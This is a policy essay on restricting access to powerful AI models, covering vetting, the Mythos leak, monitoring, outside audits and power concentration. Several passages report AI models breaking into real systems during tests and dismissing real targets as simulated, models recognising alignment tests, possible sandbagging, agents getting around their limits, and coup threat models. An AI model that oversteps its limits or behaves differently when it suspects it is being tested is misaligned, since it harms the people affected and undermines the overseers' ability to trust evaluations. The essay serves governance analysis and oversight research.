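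Anthropic has applied the idea to some products. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code but can't prompt it themselves. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes. This lets the company serve many more customers with lighter checks, although a detailed description of a flaw can still help an attacker. The arrangement doesn't suit penetration testers, because the exploit they need is the dangerous output.

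Biologists have also proposed linking the depth of vetting to the question asked. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 test prompts into three groups. Under its proposal, models would answer the harmless ones for anybody, and answer questions about subjects such as general virus engineering only for verified researchers. Models would refuse the most dangerous questions, such as how to evade the screening of DNA orders, even for most verified scientists. Biosecurity specialists who test the safeguards could get an exception after deeper vetting. Anthropic's programme partly follows this approach, because customers approved for cybersecurity work are still subject to the biology safeguards.

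### How unauthorised users reached Mythos

The most prominent access failure of 2026 began with a supplier rather than a customer. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The group used this person's access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

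Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence of any effect beyond that environment, according to The Next Web. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* adds that the environment was separate from the systems for paying customers. Anthropic announced no specific change in these statements. The October rules for the Cyber Verification Program include measures that would make a similar leak harder, such as company-controlled devices. But the rules apply to customers and wouldn't have stopped a contractor who had access through Anthropic's own supplier.

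David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. Some invented numbers show why. If each of 5,000 people has a 0.1% chance of leaking access in a year, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

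For a single team of 75, the chance of a leak is about 7%, which is a good argument for seat limits. But a hundred such teams, with 7,500 people in total, would make a leak nearly certain again. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model. The incident doesn't establish that, because this group relied on an insider and a lucky guess, though a state intelligence service could also try to recruit an insider.

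### Other ways past the checks

A lone criminal would probably find it hardest to fake an identity, since that takes a convincing document and a matching face. A well-funded group could register a company, wait a year and hire two qualified testers who are unaware of its real purpose. Automated checks can also fail when no one is attempting deception. OpenAI corrected a technical error in its own verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It didn't say whether any of those users had been ineligible.

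Stolen credentials let an attacker skip the identity check. Physical security keys make this much harder, because a password alone no longer works. Replacing API keys every week limits how long a thief can use one, but a week is a long time if the model can attack a small network in hours. Neither measure helps against an insider who signs in properly and then passes the results to someone else.

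Resellers create a similar problem, because the developer may not know who is sending the requests. OpenAI bars customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for others, and directs companies that want to serve clients to a separate partner programme. Anthropic allows a security firm to use the model for clients if the firm's own staff operate it and review everything the client receives. The firm is then responsible for vetting its clients, and Anthropic has to trust it to do so.

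The last kind of failure can happen without dishonesty, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three similar cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A trusted partner had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described it as a simulation without internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the activity before Anthropic told them. Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

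### Why a good check rejects so many honest people

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are criminals. The vetting check rejects 95% of the criminals and only 2% of the honest applicants. It stops 19 criminals and admits one, but it also turns away about 200 honest applicants, more than ten for each criminal it stops.

In general, if $p$ is the share of applicants who are criminals, $s$ the share of criminals whom the check rejects and $f$ the share of honest applicants whom it wrongly rejects, the number of honest people rejected per criminal stopped is

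$$R = \frac{f(1-p)}{sp}$$

The result depends heavily on $p$, which no developer knows.

| Criminals among 10,000 applicants | Criminals stopped | Honest applicants rejected | Honest people rejected per criminal stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 196 | About 1 |
| 20 | 19 | About 200 | About 10.5 |
| 2 | About 2 | About 200 | About 105 |

Stopping 19 criminals may be worth inconveniencing 200 people, especially if those people can still use the ordinary model. But a rejection is weak evidence of bad intent, because in the middle case more than nine in ten rejected applicants are honest.

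A second, more careful review can help a great deal. Suppose reviewers correct 90% of the wrongful rejections but also let in 10% of the rejected criminals. About 20 honest people would then be shut out instead of 200, and about three criminals would be admitted instead of one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage each criminal could do, so it probably is for malware analysis but may not be for attacks on power grids.

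Neither company's rules describe an independent appeal. If a Daybreak applicant remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check and still being turned down, although Anthropic's programme had approved them instantly. Support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason that the researcher had no way to find out.

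Anthropic invites approved customers to contest a blocked request through a form and promises that its team will review the specific block, according to a letter published by Fintable (2026). Applicants rejected from the programme can only reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

Letting applicants retry also gives criminals more chances to pass. If a criminal has an independent 5% chance of passing each time, ten attempts give a 40% chance of passing at least once. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a forged document that fails once will often fail again. But a genuine document that the software wrongly rejects will often fail again too. A human reviewer can look at what went wrong and help the honest applicant without giving forgers more attempts.

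### Monitoring after admission

Monitoring can reveal warning signs that an application can't, such as an approved account that suddenly sends far more requests than usual or signs in from an unexpected country. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a provider can detect these patterns without reading the content. But the system may flag many legitimate users, because nobody yet has good records of normal behaviour for comparison and because a security team responding to an emergency will also behave unusually.

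Reading the content of requests shows more about intent, but a defender's requests may contain private source code, customers' data and details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic keeps the data of Mythos users for 30 days by default, and people may review what the automatic system flags. Anyone who stole the stored requests could get a list of weaknesses without needing access to the model.

The search for further incidents like those of July shows how much reading this can involve. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. These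 were Anthropic's own transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A similar search of customers' work would have an AI read millions of private conversations to find a handful of serious cases.

Both companies are trying to reduce this drawback. Anthropic at first excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps none of their data. In September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. Requests stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, and Anthropic's software checks them there. OpenAI requires a system called Private Safety Processing for GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention.

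Until Anthropic's system is generally available, some approved organisations that already had an exemption can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data. They get the most privacy, but if someone stole one of their accounts, Anthropic would have no stored requests showing what the thief had done.

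## Can outsiders verify that a restriction is justified and kept?

If a developer keeps no record of what a vetted customer did with a model, nobody can check it afterwards. Complete records would still settle only part of the matter, because a company that restricts a model makes four separate claims:

- The model has the dangerous capability that the company gives as its reason.
- Only approved customers can use the model.
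- The safeguards on any public version work.
- The company applied its criteria evenly to everyone who wanted access.

Evidence for one claim does little to verify the others. The UK's AISI confirmed in April that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, but its tests could not have shown that a private chat group was already using the model without permission.

### Testing for a dangerous capability

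Showing that a model has a capability is easier than showing that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test machine has demonstrated that it can, but a model that fails may lack the skill, have refused the task, or have been given poor instructions. Outsiders can therefore confirm a reason for restricting a model more easily than a reason for releasing it.

Outside testers still have to check whether a company is exaggerating its model's abilities, since it can gain from a reputation for building powerful models. For example, they should find out whether the model had to search a whole program for a flaw or received the faulty lines of code. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss dangerous capabilities or overestimate them. They propose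 three levels of access.

| Access level | What evaluators can use | What it allows | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and written reasoning, a version without refusal training, filters they can switch off, and basic information about training and safeguards | Basic assurance, and detection of obvious problems | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | In addition, retraining on their own data, the probabilities behind each answer, and details of the developer's tests | Better estimates of the model's full ability, and targeted attacks on safeguards | Significant jumps in capability |
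| AL3 | In addition, the model's internal activity, full test reports and transcripts, and more time | Probably the most accurate assessment, including a search for hidden abilities | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a paying customer has. Someone who asks a commercial model how to grow a dangerous virus and is refused can't tell whether the model could have answered. At AL1, an evaluator can ask a version that doesn't refuse. At AL2, the evaluator can see how likely the model was to give a dangerous answer, instead of asking the same question thousands of times, and can retrain the model to bring out skills that ordinary questions miss. AL3 helps evaluators detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), because signs of it may appear in the model's internal activity even when its answers don't reveal it.

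The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define this in practical terms. It says appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their three levels, but this is their own reading, and they acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement. The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of two Claude models released in 2025 had about one week.

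By these criteria, deciding whether to release a model like Mythos Preview calls for AL3, because so much depends on the result. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full access to a closed model's internals. They thought the companies could clearly provide AL2.

Deeper access is especially risky when a model is restricted, because every evaluator is one more person who could leak or misuse it. A dishonest evaluator could use the version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording their activity.

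The tests can be dangerous too. In its July test of Mythos 5, AISI left the cyber safeguards off, as a test of capability requires, and turned on internet access to give the model a real attacker's tools. The model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. A rule that made every release depend on AISI alone would have been hard to apply during the pause.

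A capability finding also applies only to the system that the evaluators tested. An agent combines a model with other software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. In the same article, Solaiman warns that other researchers may need the model's weights to reproduce a test. Few outsiders will get the weights of a restricted model, so most people have to trust whoever ran the original test.

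### When the model suspects a test

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and a model that recognises the test could behave better than usual. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This finding seriously weakens any claim that the model is safe because it behaved well in such tests. It also casts some doubt on low scores in capability tests, since a model that suspects a test could deliberately underperform. But it does not undermine a demonstration of capability, because an exploit that works is just as dangerous if the model suspected a test when writing it.

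A model's belief that it is in a simulation does not excuse bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that is quick to decide that real people are simulated could make the same mistake when deployed.

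The 96% figure doesn't measure how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, since a model could suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would have. The figure would also mean less if the model were nearly as suspicious during ordinary work. If it also suspected a test in 90% of real tasks, for example, its suspicion would be a poor guide to when it could misbehave without being caught.

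In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer, or by how much. Without that estimate, outsiders can't correct the audit's results for the bias. A regulator can at best give less weight to good behaviour in tests and more to limits that work however the model behaves.

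One such limit is monitoring the model during real use, often with a second AI that reads the model's actions and reasoning. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### What a clean test of the safeguards shows

Suppose evaluators make 300 attempts to get a harmful answer from a public model and the safeguards block every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes in 300 attempts is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

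$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 0.01% would require about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many attempts people make. At that rate, about 10,000 of every million harmful requests would get through, and an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

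The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the evaluators tried 30 kinds of request ten times each, and all ten attempts at each kind had the same result, they would effectively have only 30 trials, and the bound would be about 9.5%. The test of Fable 5's safeguards on the V8 browser benchmark has this problem, because its 410 attempts covered at most 41 different flaws. A developer that reports only the number of attempts makes such a result look more precise than it is.

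A larger problem is that attackers don't choose their requests at random. A filter might block every ordinary request for an exploit but miss the same request in an unusual format. A test of three hundred ordinary requests would almost certainly miss this gap, but an attacker who found it could use it every time and tell others. The 1% bound would still be correct for ordinary requests, but it wouldn't apply to this attacker's chance of success.

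A more useful test gives skilled people time to adapt and measures how long they need to break the safeguards. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which covers AISI's work up to December 2025, said that testers could bypass the safeguards on every system they had examined. But the time they needed to find a general method rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. Hours of expert work will deter a casual user, but a well-funded group can afford them, and once somebody publishes a method, others can use it in minutes.

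Developers can make these tests more demanding by letting evaluators see how the safeguards work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their filters, along with details of their design and known weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. But a developer may change the filters a week after a test, and attackers keep inventing new methods, so outsiders would have to repeat the tests for as long as the model is on sale.

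### Can tests prove that a danger is absent?

Some researchers doubt that better testing can close the gap. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't take steps towards escaping human control. But a model with no hidden objective and a model that conceals one whenever it might be in a test would give evaluators the same answers. Evaluators who see only those answers can't tell the two models apart, however many questions they ask.

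Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and compared seven of them more closely. In all seven, evaluators did not routinely have enough access to check everything the rules seemed to require. Seth and Sankarapu rated California's frontier AI law, SB 53, worst of the seven because it assumes a kind of access that outside evaluators don't have. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and their ratings involve a good deal of judgement.

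Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside the model, using three checks together. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Evaluators would also alter parts of the internal activity to see whether the behaviour changed, and compare the model before and after its safety training. An independent body would set minimum pass marks in advance, and the evaluators would publish the result even if the developer's claim failed.

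Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this could replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe might detect something that tends to accompany deception rather than deception itself, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe without making it more honest. Agreement between three methods would make such mistakes less likely. If the methods were still unreliable, they say, governments should ask developers to prove less.

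The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is that regulators don't need proof that a danger is absent. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on evidence that the risk is low enough. They could do the same for AI by combining tests with limits, such as restricted access, that reduce the damage if a model has bad aims. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than how AI models do, and that a limit only reduces risk while it holds. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the limits placed on them.

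The reply is convincing when the worry is misuse. A regulator doesn't need to know a model's hidden objectives to decide that it is too good at writing exploits to be generally released. The reply is much less convincing when a developer wants to give an agent more freedom because it behaved well in tests, since that decision depends on whether the agent has hidden objectives, which the tests can't show.

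### Who is really using the model?

The claim that only approved customers can use a model is also a claim that no one else can. The usual evidence is an access log, which records which account sent each request and when. An auditor can compare the accounts in the log with the list of approved customers. But the log identifies the account, not the person using it. The chat group that reached Mythos Preview used a contractor's access, so its requests may have looked legitimate.

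An outsider also has to trust that the log is complete. In August, while assembling files to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts missing from its first search for break-ins. It might not have found them if it hadn't had to prepare evidence for an outsider.

Auditors could check the paperwork for a random sample of approved accounts. The formula for clean tests works better here, because the company can't prepare the sampled accounts for the audit if it doesn't know which ones the auditor will choose. If 300 accounts drawn at random from a long list all have proper documents, probably fewer than 1% of the approvals lack them. Project Glasswing had only about 200 partners in June, so an auditor could check them all. Checking the thousands of people who may have access at those partners would be much harder, and no sample of approved accounts would include someone who got in through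 a supplier.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that auditors who report to a company's board should regularly examine its access controls, logging and protection of the weights. Banks and listed companies already have such auditors. Findings about these controls would stay valid for longer than findings about a model's behaviour, because the controls change more slowly. At the end of 2025, AI companies obtained security certificates and paid for outside tests of particular models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking their controls as a whole. Outside checks also largely excluded the companies' own use of models before release. This omission is serious because the most capable model in OpenAI's July incident was an internal prototype unavailable to customers.

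Anthropic has begun to let outsiders see more of its internal work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

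METR's reviewers had different amounts of access in its earlier reviews. In 2025, METR worked from internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, the reviewers could read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report of August. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it didn't do so or remove anything.

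By contrast, when METR got deeper access, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. METR now knows much more, but readers can check less of its reasoning and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is still an improvement if METR has less reason than Anthropic to mislead them.

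The October assessment was about AI's effect on research at Anthropic and did not check the customer list. Embedded evaluators could also check that list. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says one of their tasks is to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also says there are no standards yet for what they should be able to see or how they should report it. People also disagree about who should appoint and pay them.

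Employees may notice things that no auditor thinks to ask about, such as a manager who gives a business partner access without the usual checks. A whistleblower could report this to an embedded evaluator, a regulator or a journalist. But such reports are irregular, and employees may keep quiet if they fear losing their jobs. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the company has kept the restriction.

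Attestation would reduce the need to trust anyone's word. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even its owner can't easily inspect or alter, and it can produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. An auditor can first approve a version of that software that admits only listed customers and keeps the filters on. An outsider can then confirm that the machine is running the approved version by comparing the fingerprints. A zero-knowledge proof serves a similar purpose by showing mathematically that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data.

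Neither method is ready for the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves could now support some checks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that hosting models with more than about 400 billion would be far too slow or expensive. Charnock and colleagues say these privacy tools need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Even perfect attestation would cover only the machines that take part, so a company could run an approved copy in an enclave and an unfiltered copy on other machines.

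| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | In use | Who was at the keyboard, and whether the log is complete |
| Security certificates | In use | Whether the company admitted only eligible customers |
| Regular audits of all access controls | Proposed, with little sign of use by the end of 2025 | Whether the controls held between audits |
| Embedded evaluators | In use at Anthropic since October | Whatever the company removes from their reports |
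| Whistleblowers | Possible now, but irregular | Breaches that nobody notices or dares to report |
| Secure enclaves | Possible for some checks on smaller models; research for the largest | Whether other copies are running elsewhere |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research | Whether other copies are running elsewhere |

### Why published or stolen weights can't be checked

All of these methods work only if the developer controls the machines that run the model. Once weights are published, other people run copies on their own hardware, which no auditor inspects, and nobody can count the copies or find out who has them. A stolen model is just as hard to trace. The developer may not know about the theft, and its logs could show perfect compliance while the thieves use their copy elsewhere.

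An audit that finds no problems with customer access means little without good evidence that the weights are secure. Auditors can examine who can copy the weights and whether the company would notice a large transfer of data. But they can't prove that the weights haven't been stolen, because a skilled thief would try to leave no record.

Publishing the model makes it easier to check what it can do, because researchers can repeat each other's tests. Outsiders would know much more about the danger, but there would no longer be a restriction to verify.

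### Did everyone face the same rules?

Suppose two water companies of similar size apply for access to a restricted model, and the developer accepts one and rejects the other. The rejected company may have had poor security, or the developer may have preferred a large existing customer. To find out which, an outsider needs to know the criteria in advance and the reason for each decision. If the developer hasn't published criteria, it can invent a respectable reason later. If it publishes criteria but doesn't record its reasons, nobody can tell whether it followed them.

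To check whether a developer applies its restriction fairly, an auditor would need the individual application files, including those of rejected applicants. A list of accepted customers leaves out everyone who was turned away, and overall rejection rates can mislead. A developer might reject more applicants from one country because it is prejudiced against them or because fewer of them meet the security requirements, and the rates alone would not show which.

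By this standard, the restrictions of 2026 are hard to check. Anthropic published a broad criterion for joining Project Glasswing but declined to name the partners it added in June, and OpenAI's support staff can't explain a rejection. The US government has published even less about its trusted partners. According to Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), the executive order contains no explicit criteria for them, and the head of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Liu wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for partners based on what an organisation does.

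Detailed criteria could help criminals prepare convincing applications, which is a fair reason to keep some fraud checks secret, such as the signs that a document is forged. But honest applicants need to know the basic requirements. A developer could publish those, give each rejected applicant a short reason, and let an auditor see the rest in confidence.

The auditor could then take a random sample of past applications, remove the names and countries, and ask a second reviewer to decide them. If the reviewer often accepted organisations that the company had rejected, and most of them came from the same few countries, the company would have to explain why. The auditor could also submit pairs of invented applications that differed only in nationality, as researchers do to study discrimination in hiring. The company would have to agree first, because false information in an application normally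 breaches its terms.

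## Who gains and who loses power when access is restricted?

Even if a developer judges every applicant for access by the same rules, a few organisations could end up with a large advantage over everyone else. Some critics think this advantage is more dangerous than the misuse that restricting access is meant to prevent. Their opponents reply that wide release also gives people power, including some whom no court or voter can hold to account.

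### The case that restriction is itself dangerous

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in response to proposals to license the development of advanced models. Howard (2023) begins *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* with the point that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who demands such a guarantee will end up allowing the public to use only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, while the company's own staff still have the full model.

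Howard expected the gap between people with the full model and everyone else to grow, because those with the model can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build the next one. Everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the weights or get a job where they were kept. He also expected the largest companies to try to control any licensing board, because it would decide who could compete. He warned that those with the full model could eventually become more powerful than any state.

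Howard thought controls would be futile because a determined company could train its own model for about $100 million. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Controls are therefore harder to get around than Howard expected, but fewer organisations can challenge the leaders. In June, a single letter from the US commerce secretary led Anthropic to switch off its best models for every customer. This is evidence against the claim that companies will outgrow states, so the more immediate worry may be a government with privileged access.

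Konwinski fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few companies. His main example is a safeguard in Fable 5 against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). When the safeguard triggered, users got a weaker model's answer without being told. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, two days after the release, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). Konwinski objects less to the decision than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

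The most extreme risk is a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a few officials or executives with exclusive access to superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking could gain enough power to seize control of a state. A head of state could use the AI's advice to fill the army with systems loyal to one person, and a chief executive could build secret loyalties into models that nobody else could inspect. *AI-enabled coups* argues that the danger is greatest when one project is far ahead of the rest. No such coup has happened, so this is a forecast. In late 2026 several companies have models of similar capability, which protects against this danger, but a restriction that held back all but one of those companies would remove that protection.

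### The case against wide release

Leicht starts from the state's monopoly on violence. Governments have kept tanks, missiles and other decisive weapons out of private hands, but models that help people attack infrastructure or design pathogens will eventually run on consumer hardware. People can sue a company or vote out a government, but they can't hold an anonymous person with a downloaded model accountable in either way.

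The worst incidents of 2026 came from closed models at careful organisations. Leicht attributes this to timing, because only those organisations had models that were dangerous enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 at attacking small networks, will be an early test of that explanation.

But Leicht doesn't want access locked down either. A government with the best AI could stay ahead by using it to monitor chips and rival developers, whereas no ruler could use the printing press to stop other people from printing. Misuse by many people could cause terrible damage, but concentrated control might be much harder to reverse. Leicht would accept far more misuse to let more of the world take part.

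Both sides agree that access gives people power, but they disagree about whether defenders can keep pace with attackers when both have the same model. Suppose one user in a thousand attempts one attack, and defences stop 90% of attacks. With 10,000 users, there are ten attacks and one succeeds. With ten million users, there are 10,000 attacks, and defences would have to stop 99.99% of them to keep the damage the same.

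Howard would reply that most of the extra users are honest and will improve the defences. This is plausible in software, because one person's repair can protect everybody who installs it. Still, by late May maintainers had fixed only 97 of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. The Stimson Center accepts that repairs lag behind discoveries, but sees this as a reason to spend more on repairs. It criticises the US government for proposing to cut $700 million from its cybersecurity agency while tightening access to models. The Center also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

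The same reply is much weaker in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. A person could therefore, without contradiction, support wide access to a model good at hacking and oppose it for one good at designing biological viruses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* similarly argues that asking whether "AI" should be open or closed ignores enormous differences in the harm that systems can do.

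### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

RUSI describes three effects of treating access as a matter of national security. The first is fragmentation. Each company has its own access tiers, and some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have or how much testing it allows. Governments also differ, as the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model under a published law, while the US threshold is classified.

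Fragmentation has one advantage that RUSI doesn't discuss. A security firm that one developer wrongly rejects can apply to another. If all developers shared one standard and one list, a mistake could shut the firm out everywhere.

Exclusion affects smaller firms first. Anthropic and OpenAI often gave major business customers early access, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). With early access, a large bank can repair its systems and learn to use the model before a small competitor has tried it. The government's trusted-partner programme, which The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes as highly sought after in corporate America, could have the same effect.

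Independent researchers lose the ability to check what companies say. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that a university group without huge computing resources can study small models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge a claim about a frontier system. A customer account would solve only part of this problem, because *Model access for third parties* points out that studying a model requires deeper access than using one to speed up research.

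Other countries have the least recourse. An American company can sue its government or lobby Congress, but Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* points out that no authority above states can enforce rules between them. These countries could also fall behind more broadly. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, warned that countries with advanced AI will be able to react and develop faster than those without it.

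The third effect RUSI describes is governments capturing companies. A developer negotiating alone with Washington has little leverage, and being a trusted government supplier is worth a lot of money. Howard feared the opposite, that companies would capture their regulator. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes how this might happen without corruption, since large companies can afford audits and safety tests that would ruin small ones. Both kinds of capture can happen at once, since a government could gain influence over three companies while its rules protected them from new competitors.

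### What the G7 discussed in June

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, days after the US barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Euronews (2026) reports that the allies realised they could lose American AI as suddenly as anyone else. French President Emmanuel Macron asked for wider access to Mythos.

The main proposal was a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected outsiders use advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations discussed it with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner (*G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). One diplomat said the partners could be either countries or companies. The choice matters because if France were a partner, its government could decide which French hospitals to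 include, but if the partners were companies, the US would choose among them.

The heads of the leading AI companies joined the leaders for lunch on the last day. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing models. Nobody made a binding commitment.

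The G7 leaders' economic statement asked finance ministers and central banks to study the risks of frontier AI, and cyber experts to share more information. It did not mention trusted partners or access to models. The summit left open who would choose the partners, what conditions they would have to meet, and whether Washington could later expel them. The allies regained access to the models when the US lifted the export controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw it again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

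### National models and Chinese open weights

*AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the June cut-off showed a need to "build out and diversify". Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. The European Commission has proposed laws to strengthen European AI and cloud computing, and RUSI mentions a British group, including the defence company BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Other projects, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, serve languages and regions that American companies may neglect.

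A national model protects a country if a foreign company switches off its service, but the country may still depend on others in different ways. Al Majalla notes that Europe's planned computing centres will probably need chips from American companies such as Nvidia. A weaker national model also can't replace a restricted one for the tasks that led to the restriction. A government might sensibly use its own model for routine administration and still ask Washington for access to Mythos to test its power grid.

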